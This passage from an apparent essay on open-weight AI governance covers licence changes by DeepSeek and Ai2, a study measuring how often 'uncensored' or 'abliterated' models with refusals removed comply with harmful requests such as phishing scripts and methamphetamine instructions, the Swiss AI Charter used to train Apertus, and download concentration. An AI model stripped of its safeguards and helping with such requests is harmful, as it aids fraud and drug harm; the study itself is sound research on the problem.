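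DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions in January 2025, when it announced that its R1 model was under the MIT licence "for clear open access". The company said that non-standard licences could increase the "cognitive burden on developers" in its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. It did not say that it now accepted the uses its old licence forbade.

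The change briefly let people use the more capable R1 for anything, while the older V3-Base still had a list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3-Base, which the European Open Source AI Index records as having a separate model licence. Anyone else who built on V3-Base had to keep its restrictions, but DeepSeek owned the model and could release its own derivative without them. DeepSeek later put a new release of V3 under the MIT licence too, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

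The third change was to the licence for Dolma, a dataset that the research institute Ai2 built to train its OLMo language models. Ai2 released Dolma in August 2023 under one of its own ImpACT licences, which gave users more or less freedom depending on how risky Ai2 judged a release to be. In April 2024 it switched to ODC-BY, which requires little more than credit.

Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that Ai2 changed Dolma's terms because researchers needed more flexibility. They had used the data in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as working out what data companies might have used to train closed models. Ai2 said it was still committed to responsible AI development and noted that it had tried to remove personal information and hateful content from the data. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch also let Ai2 release OLMo under Apache 2.0.

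None of the three organisations said it had changed its mind about a harmful use. Stability AI and Ai2 were responding to users who found the terms confusing or too narrow, and DeepSeek wanted to spare developers from reading an unfamiliar licence. On a strict reading, DeepSeek and Ai2 fail the stability test because they gave up rules without giving a reason to think the rules were wrong. A kinder reading is that they kept their values but lost confidence in licences as a way to express them. Ai2's statement fits this reading well, since Ai2 had already acted on the same concerns by filtering the data.

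Three famous cases can't show how often developers change course, because developers don't usually announce that a licence is staying the same. They do show a practical problem for users, which is that releases in the same model family can end up with different rules. Ai2 let people apply the new terms to copies of Dolma they already had, but a developer that tightens its terms usually can't do the same to copies it released under looser ones. A user who wants fewer restrictions can therefore choose whichever release has them, older or newer.

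### Whether models behave as the rules suggest

In October 2025, Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, published the largest test of how uncensored models respond to harmful requests. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak", and kept 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Some of these repositories may not contain uncensored models, because the search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock".

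Running thousands of models would have cost too much, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, along with five models that still had their original training. Sokhansanj used a script to choose large, recent models from different families that could run on high-end consumer hardware. Each model received 50 requests, which DeepSeek's R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had edited. They included requests to write a phishing script aimed at elderly people, to deny the Holocaust and to explain how to make methamphetamine.

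OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. Answers that made no sense counted as refusals. Sokhansanj labelled 300 of the answers by hand, and 99.3% of those labels matched GPT-5's.

| Version of the study | Modified models complied | Unmodified models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, September 2025 | 74.1% | 18.8% |
| Journal article, October 2025 | 80.0% | 19.2% |

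The figures in the first row come from Sokhansanj's preprint and still circulate, but the peer-reviewed figures replace them. In both sets of figures, the difference is far too large to result from which 20 models the script happened to pick. The exact percentage is less certain, partly because seven of the 20 came from a single redistributor.

The unmodified models also behaved differently from one another. One of DeepSeek's distilled models complied with 39% of the requests, so the other four must have averaged about 14%. A person who switches from one unmodified open model to another may therefore get noticeably different refusals.

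The study also classed about half of the repositories as derivatives of Llama, whose licence restricts use. It sorted models partly by their names and tags, so some may share only Llama's design. Still, Meta's restrictions evidently did not discourage people from removing its models' refusals, which produced models that readily help with uses the licence prohibits.

By this test, behaviour often doesn't match the rules, but the result depends on whose rules define an unsafe request. Sokhansanj included many of the 50 requests because Chinese regulations restrict their subjects. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another for ways to organise an unauthorised strike in Shenzhen. A model that wrote the poem counted as complying with an unsafe request, though many people would consider refusal the problem.

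Modified models' compliance also rose unevenly, with the smallest increase for requests that expressed prejudice, such as explaining why women are less suited to leadership. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may not care much about this category. If so, they had preferences about what to change, even though calling a model "uncensored" implies that they had none.

### Charters and single uploaders

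The most ambitious attempt to write down a model's values since BigScience's months of deliberation comes from Switzerland. In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model with public weights, code and training data. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026.

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) includes a two-page Swiss AI Charter. Its 11 articles cover topics such as accuracy, preventing harm, respecting personal choices and keeping humans in control, and draw on Swiss traditions of neutrality, consensus and direct democracy. The Apertus team wrote the articles, then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each one. About 88% of the respondents passed an attention check.

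Average agreement was 97.3%, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. The principle of preventing harm had the most emphatic support, with 91.3% saying chatbots should always follow it. The lowest agreement was 92.6%, for an article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice.

The team says the survey gives it confidence that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. That interpretation is generous, because hardly anyone opposes clear and accurate answers, and respondents saw each principle on its own, with no rival version to choose instead. Real disputes arise when two principles conflict, such as a person's right to decide for themselves and the duty to prevent harm. Respondents ranked the Charter's article on resolving such conflicts among the least important.

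Also, survey respondents could approve the text but not change it. The team plans to invite other institutions and communities to refine the Charter, which would be closer to BigScience's procedure.

The Apertus team used another AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to rate answers to controversial questions against the Charter, and an existing scoring model for all other questions. The team gave Qwen the Charter and told it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without explaining the rating. During training, an answer's reward depended on how it ranked against ten that Apertus had generated. An answer that scored at least as well as eight of the ten would receive 0.8. This trained Apertus to prefer the available answers that Qwen rated closest to the Charter. The team also recommends that anyone who runs Apertus as a general chatbot include a summary of the Charter in its standing instructions.

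A charter of Swiss constitutional values depends on a Chinese company's model for its interpretation, which is strange. The team tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer steadily worse and checking whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that its scores reflect neutrality as Swiss citizens understand it. By May 2026, slides by Schlag (2026) described several open-weight models acting as judges, still without direct human feedback. Using more judges should reduce the influence of any one company's training, though all of them could share a bias.

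An uploader who removes a model's refusals consults nobody and needs no survey. Set beside the others, the procedures look like this:

| Rules | Who chose them | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's licence | BigScience's participants | Join the project and argue |
| Swiss AI Charter | The Apertus team | Rate the finished articles |
| A licence from the generator | The website's makers, then one developer | Propose different clauses or write their own licence |
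| An uncensored model | One uploader | Use another model or make one |

Many people in open-source communities would call the arrangement in the last row fair, because nobody has to accept an uploader's choices and anyone who dislikes them can publish a rival version without asking permission. BigScience instead offered people a say in one decision. The freedom to publish a rival version is worth most to people who can fine-tune a model.

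Little is known yet about which procedure members prefer. The Apertus survey covered whether people liked the principles but not whether a university team should write them, and there seems to be no comparable survey of Hugging Face's users.

### Disagreement or choice

This variety could be read as a failure to agree. McDuff and colleagues worry that a growing number of slightly different licences will confuse people and weaken them all. One developer they interviewed decided against modifying an existing licence because others would struggle to tell "license A and B" apart. The researchers propose "standardized customization", in which everyone shares a core of common terms and adds clauses for special cases such as medicine.

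Others see variety as the purpose of open weights. Hartford wanted each group to be able to have its own model, so by his standard a hub where every model refused the same things would have failed. Sokhansanj also sees some value in variety, and suggests that models which adapt to the values of a community or person might attract people who now feel they need a fully uncensored model.

The argument for choice is convincing when people really disagree and whoever chooses a model bears the result. Someone in Taipei and an official in Beijing will not agree on one answer to the request for a poem, so two models serve them better than a compromise. The argument fails for a woman whose likeness appears in a sexual deepfake, because she bears the result of a choice other people made.

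It also doesn't explain most of the differences between licences. Nobody seems to have asked for BigScience and Meta to define harassment differently, and no user benefits from having to compare the definitions. Uneven removals by a single hub are no better, since users don't choose what the hub removes or exempts. A shared core of terms would get rid of much of this inconsistency while still letting anyone add rules or publish a model that answers more questions.

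If choice were working as Hartford hoped, there would be many models with distinct values, and users could tell them apart. The known derivatives differ mostly in how much they refuse. However, the researchers who counted them searched for words like "uncensored", so they would have missed a model carefully trained to reflect Catholic or Confucian ethics. Model cards wouldn't help much either, because they seldom describe what a model refuses. To find out how varied the derivatives' values are, someone would have to put the same contested questions to a broad sample of them.

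### Busy accounts and default settings

Very few people take part in a vote about a model's values, while millions download whatever is easiest to get. Sokhansanj found that five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads of the models in the study, and 20 accounts for 85.8%. The busiest, mradermacher, had 1,593 repositories and 9.2 million downloads. By comparison, Apertus had passed four million a year after its launch, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

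One of these download figures is probably wrong or covers a shorter period. The study reports only 2.76 million downloads for all repositories in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models, yet mradermacher, which mainly publishes in that format, supposedly had more than three times as many by itself. The concentration is still believable, because the 10a Labs study of uncensored models found something similar among redistributors.

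Redistributors mostly repackage other people's models, so a large share of downloads gives them less power over values than it would give a developer. They are also replaceable. An account called TheBloke once supplied many of the most popular compressed models, and when it later became much less active, others were ready to do the work.

Sokhansanj sees an opportunity in the concentration, since anyone promoting a norm could start by talking to a few dozen people. For example, if the owners of the five busiest accounts agreed to show a refusal score on every page, most people who downloaded an uncensored model would see one. The owners would have to automate the tests, and they would have no obligation to agree.

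The original developers' default choices probably matter more. All the repositories in the study had 43.1 million tracked downloads combined, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most people evidently keep the refusals that the original developer trained into a model. Alibaba's staff, who did not ask the public, therefore had more influence over what open models will discuss than the Swiss survey or BigScience's questionnaire did.

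Services that run models for paying customers add another default. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from many companies, and found one uncensored model among the 529 on offer. Developers could still download other uncensored models and run them on rented machines, but those who picked from the list would almost always get a model with its refusals intact.
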